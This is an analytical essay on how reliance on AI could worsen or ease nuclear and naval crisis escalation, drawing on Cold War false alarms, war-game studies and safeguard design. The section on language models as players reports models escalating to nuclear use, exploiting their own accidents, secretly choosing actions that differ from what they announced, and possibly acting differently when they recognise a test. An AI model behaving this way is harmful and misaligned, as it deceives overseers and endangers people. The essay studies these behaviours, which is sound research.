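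Petrov, an engineer by training, knew the warning system well enough to distrust it. Officers will find this harder with AI models that nobody can fully explain and that suppliers replace every few months. But human judgement is unreliable, as the crew of the *Vincennes* showed. If Orlov's memory is right, one man's judgement on B-59 nearly led to the use of a nuclear weapon before the judgement of others prevented it.

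More information might not always have helped. In November 1983, Soviet air forces went on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, decided not to raise the readiness of American forces in response. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reports that, according to signals intelligence, the alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots did not have all of this intelligence at the time. If an AI system had assembled it within the hour, he might have found it much harder to leave readiness unchanged.

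### Sagan and the sceptics

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used incidents like these to test two theories about dangerous technology. According to the first, well-run organisations can make it very safe with backups, training and discipline. According to the second, the theory of "normal accidents" that Kunertova applies to military AI, such measures cannot prevent every failure. Sagan concluded that the history of American nuclear weapons fits the second theory better.

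Sagan considers an alarm that ended well weak evidence of safety, because small changes might have made it end badly. The 1979 false alarm would have been harder to dismiss if the Soviet Union had tested missiles that morning. Such a coincidence is plausible, since the launches from the Kuril Islands came only 11 weeks before the chip failed. A similar coincidence did occur on 28 October 1962, when operators at a radar station in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba and a real satellite came over the horizon. They reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. Phillips notes that the radars that could have contradicted them were not working, and that the unit that normally warned of passing satellites had been reassigned because of the crisis.

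Sagan also argues that backups can create new dangers. A B-52 near Thule reportedly helped clear up the 1961 blackout, and SAC kept bombers there to watch over the station. In January 1968, one of them caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base with nuclear weapons aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Phillips writes that a nuclear explosion would have cut the station's links and caused an automatic sensor to report a nuclear detonation. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system that looked for roughly the same combination of lost contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

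Hart and Goldwater, however, wrote that the 1980 alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Their figures support this. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences on detections of possible threats to North America. They called a second-level conference only four times, twice over sensor detections and twice over the false data from the exercise software and the chip. They never called a third-level conference, which would have brought in the president.

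Even so, the two senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had identified the error. They wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Repeated false alarms may therefore reduce the risk of accidental war but increase the risk that officers will neglect signs of a real attack and be taken by surprise.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that wars begin by accident. He has argued that the leaders of 1914 understood that mobilisation meant war and ordered it anyway, whereas the standard account of the First World War is that mobilisation plans dragged governments into a conflict none had chosen. On this view, leaders decide how to respond to an incident based on what they want and fear. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an article in Foreign Affairs, adds that American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a U-2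 over Cuba in 1962, and that Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war. When the United States went to war with Iran two years later, it did so by choice.

Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about the defence of Taiwan, argue that governments that believe war can start by accident will be so cautious that they signal weakness and invite an attack. This is a fair warning against treating every patrol as a possible cause of war, but it is no reason to tolerate a faulty warning system, which deters no one.

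Trachtenberg's history is convincing about 1914, when governments had weeks to correct each other's mistakes by telegram. It is a less certain guide to decisions that must be made in ten minutes, and there is no record of such decisions before the missile age. The nine incidents in the table partly support both sides. Equipment failed, people were unsure of the cause, and several suspected an attack, so the middle steps towards escalation clearly happen. But almost everything people did in response could be undone within an hour.

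### The selection problem

Every incident in the table ended without war, and it would be easy to conclude that such incidents are safe. The record is too short for that. Suppose that each of the nine had a 10% chance of leading to war. All nine would still have ended peacefully 39% of the time:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

If each incident had only a 1% chance of escalating, there was a 91% chance that all of them would end peacefully. The actual record is about 2.4 times as likely under this assumption as under the higher-risk one. Someone who initially thought the two assumptions equally plausible should now give the lower-risk one a probability of about 70%, so the question is far from settled.

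The result depends heavily on which incidents the calculation includes. If it uses the 147 conferences instead, a 10% chance of war each time can be ruled out, because the odds against avoiding war every time would be millions to one. A 1% chance would still leave a 23% probability of no war. But most of those 147 detections were never likely to frighten anyone, so they are weak evidence about a night like the one on B-59.

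Nuclear cases are also hard to learn from because, if one of these alarms had led to all-out war, few historians would be left to record it. People who study the alarms will therefore tend to find that none led to such a war, whether the risk was low or high.

The case for danger also relies on selected evidence. Lists of near misses include the most dramatic incidents and leave out routine ones, such as the 3,703 ordinary conferences that American officers held in the same 18 months. The stories also tend to become more dramatic as people retell them. Retellings of the 1961 blackout, for example, added a third radar station.

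Secrecy hides an unknown number of other incidents. The Pentagon kept the 1961 blackout quiet for four months, partly because it feared the public would think an error had brought the country to the brink of war. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment, although its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. Much less is public about Soviet incidents, and almost nothing about Chinese ones. The missing cases could all be trivial, or some could be worse than B-59.

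The sceptics' list of wars is also biased. If historians count a war as deliberate whenever a leader ordered it, they will find very few accidental wars, even if some of those leaders acted on false reports. Leaders also have little reason to admit that a false report misled them.

A search for near misses excludes, by definition, false alarms that led to violence. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack by North Vietnamese boats. Historians now generally agree that no attack took place and that the crews had misread their radar and sonar. Within hours, the commander on the scene cabled that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a full review before any further action. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day, and within the week Congress authorised President Johnson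 to use force in the region.

Trachtenberg's argument partly holds even here. Johnson's advisers had drafted a resolution of this kind months earlier, and one of the destroyers had actually been attacked two days before. The false report may have provided the occasion for an escalation that was coming anyway. But the commander's doubts reached Washington before the bombers took off, and the raid still went ahead.

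## What war games and experiments show

In a war game, researchers can put the same crisis to dozens of teams and change one detail, such as whether the players have an AI adviser. Researchers can't rerun a real crisis to find out, for example, whether the United States would still have bombed North Vietnam in August 1964 if its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin had had better sonar operators.

These studies test different things, so their results are easy to misapply. A game with an AI adviser measures the effect of advice. A game in which players learn that an enemy has hacked their command system measures the effect of a known vulnerability. When language models play the leaders, the result reflects the models' choices and involves no human decisions. Armed forces often test other things, such as how well AI tools plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners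 in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) describes a trial in which the best of several AI tools drew up courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. This result has little bearing on escalation.

### AI as an adviser and AI in charge

Christopher Whyte, who teaches homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals to find out how an unfamiliar AI system affects decisions in a crisis. The simulations compared a crisis without AI, one with AI as a decision-support tool, and one in which AI had the authority to make decisions. According to the school's summary of the resulting paper, *Bolts from the blue*, people with AI as a tactical aid behaved much as they would in any crisis. When AI was in charge of several parts of the response, people hesitated, reported more uncertainty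 and asked for more intelligence.

Whyte found similar caution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025). American national security decision-makers became wary and less assertive when they saw AI tools shaping key events, but not when AI was absent or gave only limited help to human analysts. How strongly they reacted depended on their training. For a related simulation about foreign interference in an election, Whyte recruited almost 700 emergency managers and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia, according to the VCU Wilder School.

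These results do not show that AI makes crises safer, because hesitation helps when an alarm is false but does harm when missiles are on their way. But they are evidence against the idea that officials will hand a crisis to a machine and follow it into war. Behaviour hardly changed when AI served as an aid, the condition closest to today's command systems. This is only partly reassuring, because people who treat AI advice like any other advice will take their usual precautions, and in the case of the Chinese ship those precautions caught a chatbot's mistake only shortly before a boarding. Whyte varied how much authority the AI had but not whether it was right.

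Whyte attributes the hesitation to compounding uncertainty about what the new tool can do, who is in command, and who is morally responsible. More exposure to AI would not remove all of this uncertainty, but an officer who has used Maven every day for two years knows the system and may instead trust it too much.

### A rival whose AI is unknown

In early 2023 the Futures Lab at CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players acted as the government of Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the organisers divided the players at random into two groups and gave them identical briefings except for one intelligence estimate, so only one group knew how far Purple State had built AI into its armed forces and government.

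The first of the game's three rounds was a standoff, for which each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple State fired cruise missiles at the ally's bases and killed four Green State advisers. In the third, it launched mass conventional strikes, which also hit Green State's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars. The organisers had scripted Purple State's moves, so it escalated whatever the players did.

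Five of the six main comparisons CSIS reports between the groups showed no significant difference. The groups used a similar mix of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, and their responses were about equally severe. They targeted similar parts of Purple State's network and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in both later rounds. In the last round, however, the players who did not know about Purple State's AI chose stronger conventional retaliation, which they described as escalating to de-escalate.

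With so few players, neither the five null results nor the exception is very strong evidence. If 30% of one group and 60% of the other would really have chosen a harsher response, a study of this size would miss the difference more often than not. And if AI made no difference at all, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time:

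1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The game tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. It mostly did not, or did so only once the fighting had become heavy. CSIS takes the null results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the game doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the players worked from written briefings and did not depend on an AI system for their view of events.

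In their discussions, some players worried that cutting Purple State's communications would worsen the advice from its algorithms, which would keep producing it from outdated information. A military that cuts its enemy's communications may therefore face an enemy that is both frightened and badly advised.

### A weak point in nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game to study how cyber weapons aimed at NC3 affect the temptation to use nuclear weapons. The game was far larger than the one at CSIS, with 580 players in 115 teams at places that included the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, and a little over half had at least 15 years' professional experience.

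Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power. A neighbour of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber tool that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told some teams that they had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour had such a tool against them. Some teams had both, and some had neither.

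| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about ten teams did, and all of them had the exploit. Roughly half of all teams had it, so if the exploit made no difference, the chance of this result would be about one in a thousand.

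This fits poorly with the argument that a state afraid of losing its command system will strike early. In the teams that had only the vulnerability, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several explained that they doubted their weapons would work. In the earlier calculation of when to strike, the vulnerability raised A, the loss a state suffers even if it acts, and so raised the threshold for acting.

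The confidence that came with having the exploit was more dangerous. Among teams with the exploit and no vulnerability, 45% used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. Experienced players were quite willing to cut a nuclear rival off from its weapons, the kind of loss that starts the rest of the causal chain. The game had no live opponent, so how the rival would have responded is unknown.

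The vulnerability did lead many teams to pass launch authority down to lower commanders or turn to automated launch so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a commander who mistook a bad software update for a cyberattack might start a nuclear war.

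These players knew about their weakness and which country could exploit it, and they never lost anything. The game therefore measures the fear of losing command and control, and players might respond quite differently to a sudden loss of unknown cause. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber tools more powerful than real ones are likely to be, so that a finding of no effect would be convincing.

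*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider's follow-up, argues that a network's structure also affects the risk of escalation. Highly centralised nodes for processing information or giving orders make a network efficient, but they can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complexity and entanglement make inadvertent escalation more likely. Maven, which replaced several separate systems, is a centralised node of this kind, though not a nuclear one.

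### The Atlantic Council and NATO study

The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, worked with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist to study how adversaries might counter military AI over the next decade. Kunertova published the results in March 2026. This study comes closest to the subject of lost situational awareness, although it was not an experiment.

The researchers first reviewed open sources and interviewed experts. They then held an unclassified workshop in Washington under rules that keep speakers anonymous. Policy experts and scholars there tested the first findings against two cases, autonomous weapons and a decision-support system. Kunertova used this material to develop scenarios of the future.

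The experts thought an adversary would most probably attack military AI in these ways:

1. Blind the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, so that no new data arrive.
2. Spread misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms know.
3. Damage undersea cables, so that data cannot move.
4. Spy on suppliers' private laboratories.

The first three would damage the operating picture. Staff usually notice the loss when a cable is cut, but they may not notice misinformation or a blinded sensor. The experts considered computing power the least vulnerable part of military AI, so they expected an enemy to attack the system's inputs before the computers it runs on.

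At the workshop, the participants also considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They had seven possible responses: diplomacy, sanctions, a cyberattack, conventional force, electronic warfare such as jamming, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Diplomacy and electronic warfare tended to come first, often together. Conventional force, cyber operations and directed energy followed. The participants saw sanctions as too slow for an immediate response. They thought the nuclear pulse the least probable and the most escalatory option, and agreed that its use over NATO territory would be unacceptable. (Kunertova describes this as a ranking by escalatory potential, but the order reads more like a ranking by preference.)

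Kunertova concludes from the discussion that involving AI does not make an attack more escalatory. The target, the physical damage and the casualties matter more, and the participants considered enemy troops close to a border more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. Earlier research that Kunertova cites supports this, since destroying a large drone is less likely to lead to escalation than attacking a crewed aircraft. The ranking also shows that the participants cared about the kind of weapon as well as its effects, because they would not accept a nuclear pulse from a burst in the air even though it might leave little or no fallout.

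Kunertova also finds that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. This is compatible with the first conclusion, because AI can leave a government's threshold for escalation unchanged and still make leaders misjudge whether an enemy has crossed it. If a missile kills 20 sailors on the destroyer, their government will care about the deaths and hardly at all about whether software guided the missile. But the government has to know what happened before it can respond. Fast systems leave less time to check a report, and opaque ones make errors harder to trace, so leaders may believe that an enemy has crossed their threshold when nobody has.

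Kunertova writes that losing real-time situational awareness in a crisis makes it less clear what happened and who is responsible, which raises the probability of misperception and inadvertent escalation. If a force depends on its AI to operate, a successful attack on that AI may also provoke retaliation that goes beyond a cyberattack.

The workshop did not test either claim. Its participants responded to a visible drone attack that was clearly described to them. The claims are expert judgements that agree with the historical cases, but they are weaker evidence than a measured result.

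Kunertova's future scenarios vary in whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes adversaries feel more threatened. In the one Kunertova considers most plausible, AI brings an advantage without increasing fear, and the escalation risk stays low, although a loss of situational awareness matters more than it used to. The most dangerous scenario combines a real advantage with growing fear. In a third, AI brings no decisive advantage, but leaders believe exaggerated claims about it and wrongly conclude that routine exercises are cover for a surprise attack. The least likely scenario has neither advantage nor fear and serves mainly as a control. The scenarios are planning tools, not forecasts with assigned probabilities.

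### Language models as players

Rivera and colleagues began this line of research in 2024 with a simulation that Stanford HAI has summarised. The simulation is relevant to command and control because military staff may ask a language model what to do, and the model's tendencies will affect the options it offers.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

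In 95% of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. Computer Weekly opened its report by saying that the models had launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios, which is wrong. Signalling covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations, and does not involve an attack. The models crossed the higher thresholds less often:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
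|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne measured escalation on a single scale that ranks threatening a strategic attack above using a tactical weapon. A model that made the threat without using a tactical weapon would presumably still count as having crossed the tactical threshold, so the tactical column may overstate how often models used tactical weapons.

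The 95% figure is less remarkable given that 81% of human teams in Schneider's second scenario put their nuclear forces on alert, which Payne's scale would count as signalling. The difference in nuclear use is larger, since only 9% of the human teams used a nuclear weapon. The comparison with human teams is rough because the models faced different crises and could play for up to 40 turns, and because every game ended with a winner, which rewards a player who keeps escalating.

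GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was passive and lost every game against other models, and its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and the model won 75% of its games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so differences in their storylines may explain part of the change. A military that tested such a model only in slow crises could misjudge what it would advise in a fast one.

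Payne's simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. It informed that model of the accident but showed the opponent only the action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, expecting the opponent to see them as reckless. Both times GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war, an accident had raised a lesser nuclear order to the maximum, but Gemini once chose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

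No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. A model that never proposes concessions would be a poor adviser to an admiral whose opponent may have made a mistake.

Other studies suggest that the AI's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that over five turns the AI used armed coast guard ships, an oil export ban, staged media footage and deniable underwater operations, but never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it too measured. Its prompt penalised escalation, which probably explains much of the difference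 from Payne's results.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested how far simple changes can reduce escalation. They had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days. They lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, or added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, and ran each version ten times.

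| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt reduced escalation by only 8%. The unchanged model took about six nuclear actions over its ten runs, and with the de-escalation prompt it took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

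The result is encouraging because the changes are easy to make and reduced escalation even in a small model with little safety training, which was a hard case. But escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version. The scores also don't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so some of the reduction may have come from giving up things that a real government would defend. A different 50 words in the prompt could also make a model more aggressive. Real crises are full of deadlines, and nobody has shown that a de-escalation prompt would have restrained GPT-5.2 under deadlines in Payne's simulated crises.

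The tendency to recommend escalation also varies by model. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to choose escalation, while versions of Claude and GPT tended to reduce the intensity of a conflict. All eight models tested gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. When a supplier replaces the model in a command system, the staff may therefore receive more or less escalatory advice than before.

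In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. A model may also respond differently if it identifies the scenario as a test, a problem that *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) addresses.

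### The missing experiment

| Study | Who decided | What the researchers varied | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whyte's two simulations | Military and policy professionals | The AI's role and authority | Reactions to AI advice and to an unfamiliar technology |
| CSIS, 2023 | 29 national security professionals | Knowledge of a rival's AI | Reactions to uncertainty about a rival |
| Schneider and colleagues | 115 teams | Cyber tools against nuclear command | Reactions to a known weakness or advantage |
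| Kunertova | Experts at a workshop | Nothing | Expert opinion |
| Payne | Three language models | Opponents, scenarios and deadlines | The models' own choices |
| Wolfe | 15 NATO officers and a language model | Nothing | Whether a model makes a believable opponent |
| Elbaum and Panter | One small language model | Randomness and instructions | How easily users can change a model's choices |

None of these studies removed or falsified the players' AI-generated picture of the situation during a crisis, so none directly tested the argument's central claim that losing situational awareness can lead to escalation.

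Several studies came close to testing a loss of situational awareness. The last round of the CSIS game destroyed early-warning radars, but it did so for both groups, and the players still received clear written briefings. In Payne's study, accidents hid an opponent's intention but showed its action correctly. European Leadership Network (2026) built a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, and tried it at a workshop on human and machine bias. Survey experiments can give people a false AI warning, much as the aircraft-identification tests gave them wrong labels, but respondents answer alone and face no opponent.

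A proper test would put teams of officers in charge of a headquarters like the one directing the destroyer. Half would get an AI operating picture and a small staff, and the other half older systems and a larger staff. Twenty minutes into the crisis, in each half, one third of the teams would keep a correct picture, one third would see it go dark, and one third would see a display that looked normal but showed launchers that do not exist. The researchers would record how long each team took to notice a problem, how likely it thought an attack was, whom it blamed, and whether it gave an order it could not take back.

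Without the teams using older systems, the experiment could show that losing situational awareness is dangerous, but not that reliance on AI makes the loss worse. A second version could put another team on the coast that doesn't know about the failure, to see how it interprets a fleet that suddenly scatters.

The number of officers required is probably one reason nobody has done this. Suppose that 10% of teams with a correct picture and 30% of those with a false one would order a strike. An experiment would need about 62 teams in each of the six conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With five people per team, it would need 1,860 officers, more than three times as many players as in Schneider's game. Using each team several times would require fewer officers, but a team that has been fooled by its display once will be on guard in every later round.

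The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that governments and funders should pay for many more experimental war games on how AI influences people making hard decisions. It cites the Institute for Security and Technology's tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command as a recent example of related work.

### Games without stakes

All this evidence is limited because nobody dies in a war game. A player can order a nuclear strike out of curiosity without facing real consequences. Players may also be more careful than real leaders, because they want to look sensible in front of colleagues and are not sleep-deprived. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, so a game's absolute numbers mean little. The 21% of teams that used nuclear weapons when they had only the exploit is not an estimate of how likely a cabinet would be to do the same.

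Differences between groups are more informative. If having no real stakes makes every team a little more reckless, the comparison between teams with and without the exploit may still hold. It would fail if real danger affected one group more than the other. For example, a team with a vulnerability might reason calmly in a game that its weapons may not work and that it should hold back, but panic in a real crisis.

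Schneider and colleagues argue that games are the best available method for studying events that are rare and mostly secret. Their game lasted about three hours and made people argue in groups, as cabinets do. They also cite Thomas Schelling's recollection that players sometimes came to see a game as real. In the first scenario, the teams relied on diplomacy, strengthened their defences and mobilised forces without attacking, much as officers in the false alarms of the Cold War mostly took steps they could reverse.

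Surveys and war games can give different answers to the same question. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, by Reddie and Goldblum, used both a survey and an online war game to study whether nuclear weapons tailored for limited use make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was smaller in the game. This is a reason to be careful with surveys of the public about cyberattacks or AI, which are common because they are cheap.

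Few players in war games have held the roles they play. Only 16% of those in Schneider's game said they had nuclear expertise, and most players in RAND's attribution exercise were analysts. Heads of government, whose reaction to losing situational awareness matters most, rarely take part.

War games have a particular weakness in simulating blackouts, because players know that someone wrote the scenario. If their screens go dark, they will assume that the designer planned it and that the cause is probably an enemy. At a real headquarters, at least in quiet times, bad updates cause far more blackouts than attacks do. Designers could correct for this by including several routine faults in every game that lead to nothing.

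## When AI reduces the danger, and how to keep a crisis clear

Showing whether reliance on AI makes a crisis more or less dangerous would require an experiment that takes the operating picture away. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, finds logical arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. The paper is about nuclear weapons, but much of the case for AI applies just as well to a destroyer.

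### What AI could do better

Suppose the aircraft approaching the destroyer is an airliner that took off late. Within a second or two, good software could find the flight in the timetable, convert the time zones, allow for the delay, and match the aircraft's signal and steady climb to that flight. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread the timetable, the signal and the climb. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes in every war, and that algorithms doing some of their work might make fewer.

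This benefit is most likely where the software has many examples to learn from. Thousands of airliners fly every day, but there has never been a large nuclear attack, so designers have to train early-warning models on simulated ones. AI should therefore be better at recognising an airliner, a passing satellite or a bad software update than at recognising the start of a war. That is still useful, because a leader who learns of the innocent explanation in time has no reason to escalate.

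AI could also give leaders more time. Horowitz argues that if software detects a launch sooner, leaders can deliberate instead of reacting on instinct, and a false warning is less likely to rush them into striking first. This helps only if checking the AI's report takes less time than the AI saved, and if leaders use the remaining time to think.

Software can also compare hundreds of independent sources at once. Comparing independent sources exposed many Cold War false alarms, but the software helps only if it shows officers where the sources disagree.

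The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work continues on using AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Software that finds intruders quickly would help staff tell a fault from an attack, provided it rarely raises false alarms.

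Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how a conflict might escalate. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes that people make all decisions, with help from a model of how China's leaders think, what they want and what forces they have. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it does not respond, a 10% chance that it attacks Guam with nuclear weapons and a 2% chance that it attacks Hawaii with them.

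Such a forecast could prevent inadvertent escalation. Planners who saw the base as an ordinary target would learn that the model estimates about a 12% chance of a nuclear response. But it is hard to know whether to believe that estimate, because there are no past strikes of this kind to check it against. Thirty would be enough to distinguish a 12% risk from a 2% risk fairly well. If the true risk were 2%, all 30 would pass without a nuclear response about 55% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time if it were 12%.

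Peters writes that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, not using it is irresponsible. Nobody can currently test that condition for nuclear crises. (Peters also repeats the mistaken claim that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games in the King's College study.) A model could still be useful for suggesting possibilities. If it listed five reasons why the launchers on the coast might be leaving their sheds, including that the admiral's own fleet had just scattered, the list would help the admiral even if the probabilities the model gave each reason were worthless.

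All of these benefits depend on how much people trust the AI. Horowitz describes three periods in how people's expectations of a new technology change. At first they expect too much of it, which makes automation bias the main danger. They then expect too little, often after accidents, and may ignore an AI that has correctly identified a warning as false. Union generals in the American Civil War similarly preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better breech-loading ones had matured. Eventually, with experience, people's expectations match the technology's performance. Users of command systems may struggle to reach that last period if suppliers replace the underlying model every few months.

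Horowitz also expects armed forces to be careful, because they want weapons that work and leaders want to control escalation. On this view, the states most confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack have the least reason to take risks with AI, while North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting. The argument is persuasive about nuclear launch but less so about Maven, which reached every US combatant command within a year of the Pentagon cutting its operational testing office by about half.

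### Safeguards inside a headquarters

An independent warning channel detects the same event without sharing the first channel's sensors, cables or software. For example, a radar can confirm a satellite's report, or a lookout can telephone in a sighting. This addresses the second link in the causal chain, the loss of situational awareness, because a disagreement between channels alerts operators to a loss they had not noticed. A second channel requires its own equipment and staff, and commanders must decide what to do when the channels disagree.

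Suppose each of two sensors raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights and detects 95% of real attacks, and their errors are unrelated:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Quiet nights with a false alarm | Real attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 95% |
| Either of two sensors | About 2% | 99.75% |
| Both sensors | 0.01% | About 90% |

A headquarters could alert its crews when either sensor signals an attack, but allow them to fire only when both do. About one real attack in ten would then go unconfirmed, and an enemy could raise that share by jamming one of the sensors.

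The 0.01% also depends on the errors being unrelated. They might not be if two AI systems from different companies replaced the sensors, one at fleet headquarters and one at air force headquarters, each with the same 1% false alarm rate. If both companies had built on the same image-recognition model, and it mistook long pipes under netting for missile tubes, both systems would report a launcher when a truck full of drainpipes parked in the coastal village. Each headquarters would then treat the other's report as confirmation.

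If half of each system's false alarms come from the shared model, the two will be wrong together on about 0.5% of nights, 50 times as often as you would expect from the table. A third system built on the same model would barely help. A different model wouldn't help much either if it analysed the same six-hour-old photograph of a real launcher that had since driven away. For an independent check, the admiral needs something like a fresh radio intercept or a person in the village who can look under the netting.

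Source labels, which link each claim to the report or image behind it, also help staff notice a false picture and prevent them from counting one report three times. Secrecy makes labels harder to use, since an ally may not have clearance to see the source. A code number can partly solve this by showing that two reports share a source without identifying that source. Labels fail when someone copies a sentence without its label, or when a language model cites a real document that does not support the claim. Software can easily confirm that the document exists, but a person may still have to read it to check that it supports the claim.

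A display can also show how old and how uncertain each entry is. When the radar loses an aircraft flying at 480 knots, the display could draw a circle around its last known position, with a radius that grows by eight nautical miles a minute. After three minutes the circle would be 48 nautical miles across, which shows the uncertainty better than a symbol moving along a guessed course. But a hundred such circles would make the map unreadable. An image's date can also mislead if it records when the file arrived instead of when the camera took the picture, and an adversary's false data may be recent.

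Practising without AI addresses the first link, reliance. If a staff of 20 spent one day a month rehearsing a battle with radios and paper maps, it would use 240 working days a year, about one full-time job. The headquarters would also have to keep the radios, the maps and perhaps more people than it needs on a normal day. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to protect human skills and judgement as the US military adopts AI, but that Congress has not passed them. Practice is least useful when everyone knows in advance when the outage will happen. Staff who rehearse only with blank screens may be unprepared for a false picture, so some drills should put imaginary launchers on a map that otherwise looks normal.

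A required second check before anyone uses force acts on the last link. It costs time, and in a real attack time costs lives. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 60%, and a check would catch 90% of false alarms without ever dismissing a real attack. A mistaken strike costs 80 units, as in the earlier calculation of when to act. If D is the extra damage that the delay allows in a real attack, the check breaks even when

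0.4 × 0.9 × 80 = 0.6 × D,

which gives D = 48. In the earlier case of a government whose map is dark but whose strike would prevent 140 units of damage, the check is worthwhile unless the delay would lose more than about a third of that. If leaders are already 90% sure, the limit falls to 8 units, so they can afford very little delay. That makes the check weakest against a convincing false picture, unless the rule applies however sure they feel.

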